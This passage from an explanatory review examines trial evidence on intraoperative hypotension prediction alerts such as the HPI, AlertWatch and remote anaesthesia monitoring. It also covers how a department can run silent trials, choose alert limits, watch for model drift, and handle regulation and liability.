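In this invented example, every step goes fairly well, but the benefit is still small. The last figure is the least certain, because low blood pressure may partly be a sign of frailty or of a difficult operation. If it were only a sign of these and not a cause of kidney injury, the alerts would prevent no kidney injuries.

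Good ratings for a monitor are not evidence that it leads to faster treatment. Aloziem, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, compared HPI monitoring with an ordinary blood pressure cuff in 30 women who had an epidural during labour. The women and their nurses rated HPI monitoring as acceptable, appropriate and feasible, with median scores of at least 4 out of 5. But the HPI group did not receive treatment for low blood pressure significantly sooner. By 75 minutes, the estimated probability of treatment was 65% with the HPI and 71% with the cuff. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in speed.

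### Minutes of low blood pressure

The first encouraging result came from a Dutch hospital trial of 60 patients who had planned surgery with an arterial line, published by Wijnberge and colleagues in 2020. The HPI group had the alert and a treatment protocol, and the comparison group had usual care. The median time with a MAP below 65 mmHg was 8.0 minutes in the HPI group and 32.7 minutes in the comparison group.

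A larger trial, which Maheshwari and colleagues published the same year, found no such effect in 214 patients. According to its protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, the researchers connected every patient to the HPI monitor but let clinicians see the index in only one of the two groups. The main measure was the time-weighted average of hypotension, which combines how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg with how long it stays there:

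$$\text{TWA} = \frac{\text{mmHg below 65} \times \text{minutes below 65}}{\text{minutes of surgery}}$$

Time-weighted average (TWA) hypotension was no lower when clinicians could see the index. TWA is the depth of MAP below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. A patient whose MAP is 60 mmHg for 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation, and at least 65 mmHg for the rest, has a TWA of 0.25 mmHg.

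The problem was probably that clinicians did not always act on the alerts. Felippe, Pinho and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, note that Maheshwari's team saw a difference in hypotension only when clinicians treated the patient after an alert. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because clinicians chose which alerts to treat and may have chosen the patients whose pressure was easiest to correct. Maheshwari and colleagues suggested a lower alert limit, to give more warning, and a simpler treatment plan that stressed acting promptly.

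Some later trials left clinicians less choice. *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* (Pilakouta Depaskouale, Archonta and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Athens that required the anaesthesiologist to intervene within two minutes of an alarm. In 77 patients having spine surgery face down, the median time below 65 mmHg was 4 minutes with the HPI and 11 minutes with usual care. But the trial's main measure was again the TWA, and the medians of 0.10 and 0.15 mmHg did not differ significantly, even in a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find an improvement because it ignores the possibility of harm.

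Felippe and colleagues combined 11 trials with 789 patients and found that HPI guidance shortened hypotension by an average of 16 minutes (95% confidence interval 7 to 26). The results varied far more between trials than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital would achieve. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reduction of about 20 minutes in major surgery, mostly abdominal. The two analyses share at least six trials, so the second hardly counts as independent confirmation.

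They also disagree about how far to trust these results. Felippe and colleagues rated 10 of their 11 trials as having a low risk of bias. Ripollés-Melchor's team rated the risk as high for every measure of hypotension, because the anaesthesiologists knew which patients had the HPI. The stricter rating is more convincing, because anaesthesiologists who know that a patient has the new device may watch the pressure more closely and treat hypotension sooner. Recording the pressure automatically, as the monitors did, prevents biased readings but not this difference in care.

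### Kidney injury, heart injury and death

The largest HPI trial measured patients' outcomes after surgery, not only their blood pressure. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917 of them. All were at least 65 years old or had other serious illnesses. In the HPI group, a score above 80 prompted the anaesthesiologist to follow a protocol for giving fluid or drugs. The comparison group received the hospital's usual care, without the HPI.

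| Outcome | HPI group (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The staff who assessed outcomes did not know which group a patient was in, and the manufacturer played no part in the trial. Every hospital had used the HPI before, so unfamiliarity with the device is unlikely to explain the results.

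The trial does not rule out a modest effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.49. Compared with the 7 kidney injuries per 100 patients under usual care, that is between about 3 fewer and 3 more injuries per 100. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%. The invented chain above would lower the rate from 7.0% to 6.6%, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect that reliably.

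The researchers also did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthesiologists followed the protocol. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the HPI failed to reduce hypotension in these hospitals or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

Smaller trials that did measure both point to the second explanation. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery. The HPI group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 under usual care. In the Athens trial, four patients in each group had kidney injury. Both trials are far too small to show that the HPI makes no difference, but their results don't suggest a large benefit.

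A study without randomisation had a similar result. *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* compared 457 patients whose clinicians used the HPI with nearly 16,000 others from a registry. The median time in hypotension was 9 minutes with the HPI and 15 minutes without it. Kidney injury occurred in about 14% of patients with the HPI and 15% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

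Most of the kidney data in Ripollés-Melchor's meta-analysis came from the large trial just described (917 of 1,310 patients), so combining the trials adds less than one might expect. The pooled odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), where a value below 1 favours the HPI. Without the large trial, it was 1.22, with an even wider interval. For death, the odds ratio was 0.96, but the interval of 0.32 to 2.83 includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

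There is less evidence about heart injury. The large trial recorded it in three patients, all in the HPI group, but probably missed many cases because most heart injury after surgery causes no symptoms. Researchers in Athens measured troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, after surgery and on each of the next three days. Among only 77 patients, they found heart injury in 6 with the HPI and 8 without it.

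Even preventing every episode of low blood pressure might not help patients much. According to Ripollés-Melchor's meta-analysis, trials of particular pressure targets have not consistently improved outcomes. One exception is INPRESS, a French trial in which a target based on each patient's usual systolic pressure reduced organ failure after surgery. But clinicians treated the comparison group only when systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg, which is very low, and they also gave the two groups their drugs differently. In a pooled analysis of other trials, allowing a MAP of about 60 mmHg did not increase deaths.

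### The alert or the protocol?

In most of these trials, the HPI group had both an alert and a protocol for responding to it, while the comparison group had neither. Suppose hypotension lasts 10 minutes in the HPI group and 30 minutes in the comparison group. The alert might account for the entire 20-minute difference, or the protocol might, because it makes the anaesthesiologist look for the cause of a low pressure and choose a suitable treatment. Statistical adjustment cannot separate their effects when every patient had either both or neither.

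The German pilot trial *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (Akbari, Koch and colleagues, 2025) added the missing group. It divided 75 patients having major face, mouth or throat surgery into three groups. One had usual care, one had a treatment protocol based on blood flow, and one had a similar protocol that started when the HPI reached 80.

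| Group | Median minutes below 65 mmHg | Episodes | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 46.0 | 7 | 11 of 24 |
| Protocol without HPI | 9.7 | 3 | 14 of 25 |
| Protocol with HPI | 7.0 | 3 | 11 of 25 |

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the HPI reduced hypotension and that the protocol alone did not, because only the HPI group differed significantly from usual care. But the protocol groups with and without the HPI had almost the same result. Most of the drop from 46 minutes came with the protocol, and adding the HPI was associated with a further drop of less than 3 minutes. With 25 patients per group, the HPI's true contribution could be larger or zero.

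The protocol without the HPI also had an early pressure limit. If blood flow was adequate and the MAP was still 70 mmHg or less, the anaesthesiologist gave a drug to raise it. This limit resembles the simple MAP alarm that predicts hypotension about as well as the HPI does.

A trial can show a benefit just because one group is treated earlier. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, a trial of 60 patients, treatment began at an HPI above 85 in one group and at a MAP below 65 mmHg in the other, so the comparison group was treated only after becoming hypotensive. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.02 mmHg with the HPI and 0.37 mmHg without it, but a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg might have achieved a similar reduction.

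The groups in the large Spanish and Jordanian trial also differed in other ways. Nearly a quarter of the usual-care patients received phenylephrine, which narrows blood vessels, but none of the HPI patients did. Almost half of the usual-care patients had a monitor that estimated blood flow, so their clinicians already had some of the information that the HPI monitor provides. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the results to the prediction alone. This applies to disappointing results too, since an unhelpful protocol could have hidden the benefit of the alert.

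### The risk of needless treatment

An early alert can also lead anaesthesiologists to treat patients who would have been fine. In their observational study, Mulder and colleagues found that about a third of HPI alarms preceded hypotension, so treating after every alarm would mean treating many patients unnecessarily.

Elmaleh, Guessous and Delvaux (2026), in *Precision perioperative AI*, argue that researchers should evaluate an alert as they would a treatment. An alert that shortens the time a patient spends with low blood pressure may also lead to more vasopressor use or to periods when the pressure is too high.

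Some evidence suggests that alerts from the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) lead clinicians to give more treatment. In a 917-patient trial, 89% of the HPI group received drugs to support the circulation, compared with 77% under usual care. Among patients given ephedrine, which raises blood pressure, the median dose was 30 mg in the HPI group and 18 mg under usual care. In Akbari's pilot, the HPI group received a median of 1,000 ml of colloid, a fluid meant to stay in the bloodstream, which was twice the usual-care median.

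Some studies also found more high blood pressure when the HPI was used. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* describes a trial of 99 patients in which the HPI group had less hypotension but spent more time with a MAP above 100 mmHg and received more phenylephrine. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of major aortic surgery, also found more high pressure with the HPI. It cites a trial in 678 older people with chronic hypertension, in whom kidney injury was most common when the MAP fell below 80 or rose above 96 mmHg. If a clinician responds to an alert by raising such a patient's MAP from 75 to 100 mmHg, the patient may still be at increased risk of kidney injury.

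Other trials do not show this pattern. In the Athens trial, the two groups received similar amounts of fluid and drugs, and did not differ significantly in time spent above 100 mmHg. Felippe and colleagues found no significant increase in vasopressor doses across their trials. Treating earlier may sometimes mean giving the same drug a few minutes sooner.

So far, the extra treatment has not clearly harmed patients. In the 917-patient trial, the risk ratio for complications was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.37). But when a trial finds no benefit, even a little extra treatment needs justification.

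### Alerts about more than blood pressure

Low blood pressure is one of many problems that can occur during surgery, so a system that monitors several of them might help patients more. AlertWatch combines the patient's readings, medical history and laboratory results in one display and issues alerts. In 2018, Kheterpal, Shanks and Tremper published a comparison of 26,769 patients at the University of Michigan. For 7,954 patients, clinicians had used AlertWatch during at least three quarters of the operation. The others had surgery in the same period with less use of AlertWatch, or before the hospital introduced it.

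The clearest improvement was in ventilation. Clinicians gave breaths larger than 10 ml per kilogram, which can injure the lungs, to 28% of patients with AlertWatch and 37% of patients treated in the same period with less use of it. Patients with AlertWatch also received slightly less fluid and had lower hospital charges. The reduction in time in hypotension was statistically significant, but the median was one minute in both groups. Heart injury, kidney injury and deaths did not differ significantly.

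Clinicians chose whether to use AlertWatch. Those who kept it open may have been more careful in general, which could explain some of the better ventilation. That bias would also tend to favour AlertWatch on patient outcomes, so the absence of any difference in outcomes is more notable.

At Washington University in St Louis, staff of the Anesthesiology Control Tower use AlertWatch software to follow many operations at once from a remote room. They review the plans for high-risk patients, discard alerts that seem unimportant, and message or telephone the anaesthesia team about the rest. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which reports the pilot trial, explains that this filtering was meant to reduce alert fatigue. The pilot measured whether patients were too cold or had high blood sugar after surgery. 2 Minute Medicine's *ACTFAST-3 intraoperative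 telemedicine program not associated with improved perioperative outcomes* reports that neither improved.

Anaesthesiologists in the operating rooms came to see the remote clinicians as valuable collaborators, according to *The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, an account by AHRQ, the US agency that funded the early work. The account describes this acceptance as necessary for any effect on patients.

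Acceptance was not enough. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the full trial, TECTONICS, which included 71,927 patients, far more than any HPI trial. Each day, a computer randomly assigned every operating room to support from the tower or to usual care.

| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
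| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% |

The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of kidney injury was 0.92 to 1.06, which practically rules out a large effect from offering this service to every patient at this hospital.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about the value of a single alert. The tower contacted the operating room about an alert in only 6.5% of supported cases, and in a sample of these contacts, the anaesthesia team followed the recommendation about half the time. So only about 3% of patients had an alert that changed their care. If those patients had twice the usual risk of kidney injury, 14%, and the alert halved it, the rate for the whole group would fall from 7.1% to about 6.9%, a difference well within the trial's uncertainty.

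Many contacts also concerned routine tasks and hospital protocols, which have little to do with death or delirium. The same anaesthesiologists worked in both kinds of room, so a reminder about one patient's blood sugar could have improved their care of later patients. For ethical reasons, usual-care rooms also received the tower's warnings about immediate danger, which may have been the most valuable.

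### Why hospital wards are different

The best recent result for an early warning system comes from CONCERN, which estimates hospital ward patients' risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Extra checks of vital signs, for example, can show that a nurse is worried before the readings look alarming. In a trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with more than 60,000 hospital stays in total, to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. The risk of death at any given time in hospital was about 36% lower with CONCERN, and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because staff recognised more patients who needed it.

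A ward nurse looks after several patients and may measure a patient's vital signs only every few hours. An alert can therefore bring help hours earlier, and a doctor's visit or a transfer to intensive care provides treatment unavailable at the bedside. During surgery, an anaesthesia clinician is already in the room with the drugs at hand, and a monitor shows every heartbeat, so an alert may save only a few minutes. The CONCERN result is good evidence that alerts can save lives where patients are seldom observed, but it does not apply to the operating room.

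### A trial that would isolate the alert

To find out what the HPI itself contributes, researchers would have to give both groups the same treatment protocol, triggered by the HPI in one group and by a simple MAP alarm at about 72 mmHg in the other.

Two trials come close to answering this question. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, describes a 142-patient Dutch trial whose protocol appeared in early 2026. In one group the alarm sounds when the HPI exceeds 85, and in the other when the MAP falls below 72 mmHg. The researchers cover part of the screen so that clinicians don't know which alarm they are hearing, which removes the main source of bias in the earlier HPI trials. It is a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tests whether the MAP alarm is worse than the HPI by no more than a small margin fixed in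 advance.

Clinicians in this trial decide whether and how to treat, as they do in ordinary practice. If both groups have the same amount of hypotension, the two alarms may be equally useful, or clinicians may have ignored both. The researchers will also record drug doses and high blood pressure, which should help to distinguish between these explanations.

The other trial, at National Taiwan University Hospital, standardises the treatment. According to *Comparing two methods to prevent low blood pressure during surgery*, it plans to include 100 patients and compares the HPI with a MAP alarm at 73 mmHg. Anaesthesiologists give fluid or noradrenaline in both groups, aiming to keep the HPI below 85 in one and the MAP at 73 mmHg or above in the other.

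An ideal trial would combine the hidden alarm of the Dutch design with the fixed treatment of the Taiwanese one. Both groups would also need the same delay before the alarm sounds and the same screen of blood flow measurements. Otherwise, the trial would test differences in delay and display as well as the score.

Such a trial could be fairly small if it only had to choose between the two alarms. An alarm can help a patient only by changing what the anaesthesiologist does. If both alarms led to the same treatments at the same times, and to as many minutes of low and high blood pressure, there would be no reason to expect different rates of kidney injury. Testing whether either alarm is better than none would be harder, because it would take a third group with the same protocol and only the usual alarm at 65 mmHg, and enough patients to compare rates of kidney injury instead of minutes of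 low and high pressure.

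## What should a department check before and after it switches alerts on?

Before switching an alert on, an anaesthesia department can find out how often it would sound in its own operating rooms and how often it would be right. Later, the department can check whether the software is getting worse. A single department treats too few patients to find out whether the alert prevents kidney injury.

Suppose a department has bought software that tracks trends in blood pressure and heart rate. The software gives a prediction alert when it calculates that MAP will fall below 65 mmHg within 15 minutes and stay there for at least five minutes. The manufacturer's accuracy figures all come from other hospitals.

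### Running the alert in silence

The department starts with a silent trial, in which the software runs on every patient and records its alerts, but clinicians don't see them. Unlike a test on old recordings, a silent trial shows whether the software works with the data the hospital's own systems send it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the hospital was now supplying PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to about 0.85. The infants in the trial were also younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney hardly helped.

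The equivalent fault in an operating room might be a faster monitor, which can stop a cumulative sum from ever reaching its limit.

P-WIN is software that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in children in intensive care. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested it in a 90-day silent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reported in *P-WIN deployment*. It predicted 73% of 99 emergencies between one and 24 hours ahead, compared with 80% in an earlier test on stored records.

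P-WIN gave 0.21 alerts per patient per day. The unit had about 96 patients at a time, so staff would have received roughly 20 alerts a day. Only 4% of alerts were right, or about one of those 20. Tweedy and colleagues also report a PPV of 12%, which counts each admission once however many alerts it produced. The 4% figure better describes what working with P-WIN would be like, because clinicians have to respond to each alert.

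The emergencies that P-WIN missed came a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. P-WIN may need a long patient record to work well, but almost every patient in an operating room is new to the software.

Silent trials have no agreed rules yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, with widely differing methods and terms. Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is writing guidance, and the project's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, mivision reports. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), a US hospital's ethics board can usually review a silent trial by a shortened procedure, but it also has to decide whether the software is a medical device.

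### Choosing the limit

Before it sees any results, the department should agree on how many alerts a day it will accept. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes an alert budget of this kind for intensive care. If software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, it produces 120 scores, and an alert rate of 5% means six alerts a day. If staff will accept only two, the rate can't exceed 1.7%, however good the AUC is.

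The department in this example allows at most one alert per operation on average and wants at least one alert in five to be correct. Its silent trial covers 1,000 operations with 120 episodes of hypotension. The software stored its risk score throughout, so the department can calculate which alerts each limit would have produced. To keep the numbers simple, no episode has more than one correct alert.

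| Limit (risk score) | Alerts per operation | Episodes caught | Episodes missed | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.50 | 114 | 6 | 8% | 9 min |
| 70 | 0.48 | 105 | 15 | 22% | 7 min |
| 80 | 0.24 | 84 | 36 | 35% | 5 min |

A limit of 60 fails both conditions. Limits of 70 and 80 meet them, and 70 misses fewer episodes and gives more warning, so the department chooses 70. It then runs the software silently at that limit for a few more weeks, because the limit that looks best in any one set of operations does so partly by chance. It also works out how well a plain MAP alarm at 72 mmHg would have performed in the same operations. If the alarm does as well, the department may not need the software.

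The totals hide large differences between types of surgery.

| Surgery | Operations | Episodes caught | Alerts per operation | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major abdominal and vascular | 200 | 64 of 70 | 0.85 | 38% |
| Orthopaedic | 300 | 26 of 30 | 0.43 | 20% |
| Minor | 500 | 15 of 20 | 0.36 | 8% |

In minor surgery, 11 of every 12 alerts would be false, so the department leaves the alert off for those cases. The screen shows that it is off, because a clinician might otherwise be reassured by the lack of alerts. In the other two groups combined, 90 of 300 alerts were correct, a PPV of 30%.

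The department should also do this check for separate patient groups. Patients on beta-blockers, for example, have heart rates that rise little when their pressure falls. Suppose 24 of the 120 episodes occurred in these patients, and the software detected 14 of them (58%), compared with 91 of the other 96 (95%). With only 24 episodes, the true detection rate for patients on beta-blockers could be from about 39% to 76%, but even the upper end is well below 95%.

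Real trials often leave such questions open. P-WIN caught 83% of emergencies in white patients and 57% in Black patients. That difference could be real or due to chance (p = 0.07), and 90 days was too short to tell which.

The department also has to test the alert with the same muting of repeat alerts that it will use in practice. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) describes a hospital-wide sepsis model whose AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, once the researchers simulated muting. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, which muted the alerts closer to when sepsis developed.

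### Why another hospital's figures are a poor guide

A model's accuracy can fall substantially between hospitals. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 28 studies and 60,796 patients. The models predict which patients' core temperature will fall below 36 °C during surgery. Their pooled C-index, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Specificity was 0.74 internally and between 0.58 and 0.75 externally. At 0.58, 42 of every 100 patients who stay warm would get a false warning, compared with 26 at 0.74.

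Yesil attributes the fall to overfitting, meaning the models learned peculiarities of their home hospital's data. The confidence intervals for the two C-indices overlap slightly, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks. Some of the models also include the total duration of the operation, which is a more basic problem for live use because nobody knows the duration until the operation ends.

Clinicians' habits differ between hospitals too. *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (Chaari, Winski and colleagues, 2025) compared 419 patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm with 438 at Seoul National University Hospital. All had similar long open operations. The average MAP during surgery was 74 mmHg in Stockholm and 82 mmHg in Seoul. At least one hypotensive event occurred in 93% of the Stockholm patients and 68% of the Seoul patients.

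In periods without hypotension, MAP was between 65 and 75 mmHg nearly half the time in Stockholm but only about a fifth of the time in Seoul. An alarm at 75 mmHg would therefore give many more false alerts in Stockholm. Chaari and colleagues suggest that the Stockholm clinicians may have been aiming for a MAP close to 75 mmHg. Software trained on Seoul's patients could flag this ordinary practice as the start of a problem.

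### Who does what when the alert comes

A good limit won't help if clinicians don't know how to respond to the alert. Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML since 2023 to predict, before surgery, a patient's risk of dying within 30 days or of needing intensive care for more than 24 hours. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used CARES-ML.

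The clinicians thought CARES-ML was promising for ambiguous cases but of limited value for routine ones. The hospital had not made clear what to do with a given score, and the scores were too general to add much to clinical judgement. Using the tool became a procedural step. Clinicians trusted it less because its inputs were opaque and evidence about patient outcomes was lacking. Training was inconsistent, and staff were unsure whose job it was to act on the score, partly because of the professional hierarchy.

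Most of this also applies to live alerts. The department in the example writes one instruction, which tells staff to check the patient and the arterial line within a minute of an alert and not to give a drug on the basis of the alert alone. The person at the patient's head responds, whatever their rank. If that person is a trainee and the cause isn't clear, they call the supervising anaesthesiologist. One named consultant is responsible for the alert and can switch it off. Training uses real alerts from the silent trial, including false ones, and episodes the software missed.

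The finding about routine cases may not carry over to live alerts. CARES-ML offers a judgement that an experienced clinician can make unaided, with the notes open and time to think. A live alert can help an anaesthesiologist notice a change, and they may be watching less closely when the patient seems healthy. They may also have to deal with a puzzling alert alone and within a minute, whereas pre-admission staff can discuss a score with a colleague.

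The interviews also include only people at one hospital who had used the tool. They show what users found difficult, but not how much each difficulty changed their decisions.

### Watching for drift

An alert can also become less accurate after it is switched on, for example if the hospital adopts a new guideline for treating low blood pressure, starts accepting sicker patients or replaces its monitors. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends watching for this with control charts, which factories have long used to detect production faults. A control chart plots a statistic over time and signals when that statistic leaves its normal range.

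One such chart uses the same cumulative sum that detects a change in a patient's heart rate, but each point is a new patient and the values added are the software's prediction errors. If the software predicts a MAP of 70 and the patient's MAP is 66, the error is −4.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated this for a hypothetical system that predicts a MAP below 65 mmHg within 15 minutes from the patient's baseline MAP and heart rate. They ran one chart for each input and a third for the prediction errors. At patient 30 they changed how the inputs related to later pressure, which lowered the system's accuracy, and slightly shifted the average baseline MAP. The charts signalled at patient 35.

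Several charts together help to find the cause. If only an input chart signals, the patients or the monitors have probably changed. If the error chart signals, the software's rule may no longer fit. But more charts bring more false signals. Each of the three had a 5% false alarm rate, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one false signal would be about 14%.

A delay of five patients is probably optimistic for real use, since the researchers chose a fairly large change and knew what normal looked like. In a real example from anaesthesia, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied a related chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signalled during the COVID-19 pandemic that the model's predicted risks no longer matched patients' outcomes. A version of the model that they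 kept retraining on new data stayed accurate.

Retraining can hide a problem by partly correcting the errors it causes. In one study's simulations of a large change, retraining delayed the signal by a median of 80 patients.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues expect the manufacturer and the hospital to share the work of reviewing the charts. The manufacturer can compare many hospitals but has an interest in good results, whereas the hospital knows when its own practice changed but sees few patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI.

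### When a good alert looks false

Drift is harder to measure once clinicians act on the alerts. In the silent trial, 90 of 300 alerts in major and orthopaedic surgery were right, and the software missed another 10 episodes. Suppose the same operations were repeated with the alerts on, and the anaesthesiologists treated early enough to prevent 60 of the 90 episodes.

| | Silent | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
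| Alerts | 300 | 300 |
| Alerts followed by hypotension | 90 | 30 |
| Episodes without an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent PPV | 30% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 75% |

The software is as accurate as before and 60 patients have avoided hypotension, but its measured performance is much worse. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective an algorithm is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. A department that judged the alert by these figures might switch it off, even though the figures fell because the alert was preventing hypotension. Updating the software on the same records could do further damage, because it would then classify patterns that used to precede hypotension as harmless.

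A department can look only at untreated patients, since their outcomes show what happens without treatment. Most of these patients have low scores, but Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that the method can still work if it compares patients with the same predicted risk. Either the decision to treat must depend on nothing besides predicted risk that affects the outcome, or any bias from such factors must stay constant over time. Neither is certain in an operating room, where the anaesthesiologist can see blood loss that the software can't detect.

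They also simulated how trust affects the time it takes to notice decay. With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the score. With calibrated trust, clinicians treated in proportion to the score, so they treated 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30%. With over-trust, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below that.

Trust made little difference when the risks changed most for patients at both ends of the scale, and may even have led to slightly earlier detection. But more trust substantially delayed detection when the risks changed most for patients with the highest scores. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 80%, and clinicians ignore the score and treat half of all patients, 50 remain untreated and their outcomes can reveal an error. With calibrated trust, 20 remain untreated, and with over-trust almost none do. The software could then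 become badly wrong about its highest-risk patients without anyone finding out.

The simulation uses simple treatment rules, so it can't show how long the delay would be in a real department. It does give a reason to avoid over-trust that is unrelated to any single patient.

The most reliable remedy is to keep the alert silent in a random share of operations. Some departments will find this hard to justify, though it is easier to defend while trials have not shown that such alerts prevent injury, and if the ordinary pressure alarm stays on. This approach also gathers data slowly. If the alert were silent in one operation in ten, the next 500 major and orthopaedic operations would yield about 30 silent alerts. If 9 of those were correct, the true PPV could be anywhere between about 17% and 48%.

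The other options are easier but provide weaker evidence. Statisticians can adjust for treatment, but only by making assumptions that nobody can fully check. Teachers can warn clinicians against relying too heavily on the score. The department can also keep charts of the inputs, which largely avoids the problem because no outcome data are required, but these charts won't show a change in how the inputs relate to hypotension.

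### The rules, and who answers for a mistake

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Alerts based on continuous vital signs do not qualify, because the exemption excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. To be exempt, software must also let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats time-critical software as failing this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

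The FDA therefore regulates live alerts of this kind as devices. Under its classification, predictors such as the HPI supplement other vital signs and patient information and should not direct treatment alone. Manufacturers once had to seek new clearance for any significant change to an approved algorithm. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let them get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so a department should ask whether its software has such a plan and how it will hear about updates.

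In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that monitors vital signs in class IIb if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. An independent body must assess class IIb software before it is sold, and this requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act if it uses AI. The act requires hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. As passed in 2024, it applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so a department should check which date is in force.

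These rules don't determine in advance who is to blame when a patient is harmed. Courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. An anaesthesiologist who ignores an alert can easily defend that decision if they checked the patient first, but much less easily if they ignored it because most alerts are false. Following a false alert is not a complete defence, because the anaesthesiologist still decides on the treatment.

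If the software misses an event, the anaesthesiologist may still be held responsible for not watching the pressure, because the ordinary monitor was showing it. The hospital may be responsible if it chose an unsuitable limit, skipped the training or ignored a signal on its control chart. The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. A new EU directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

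Investigators of such a case need to know what the clinician could see. The department should store each alert with its time, the reading that triggered it, the score, the limit and software version in use, whether the alert was muted or switched off, and the clinician's response. Without the muting record, nobody can later tell whether the clinician ignored an alert or it never reached the screen.
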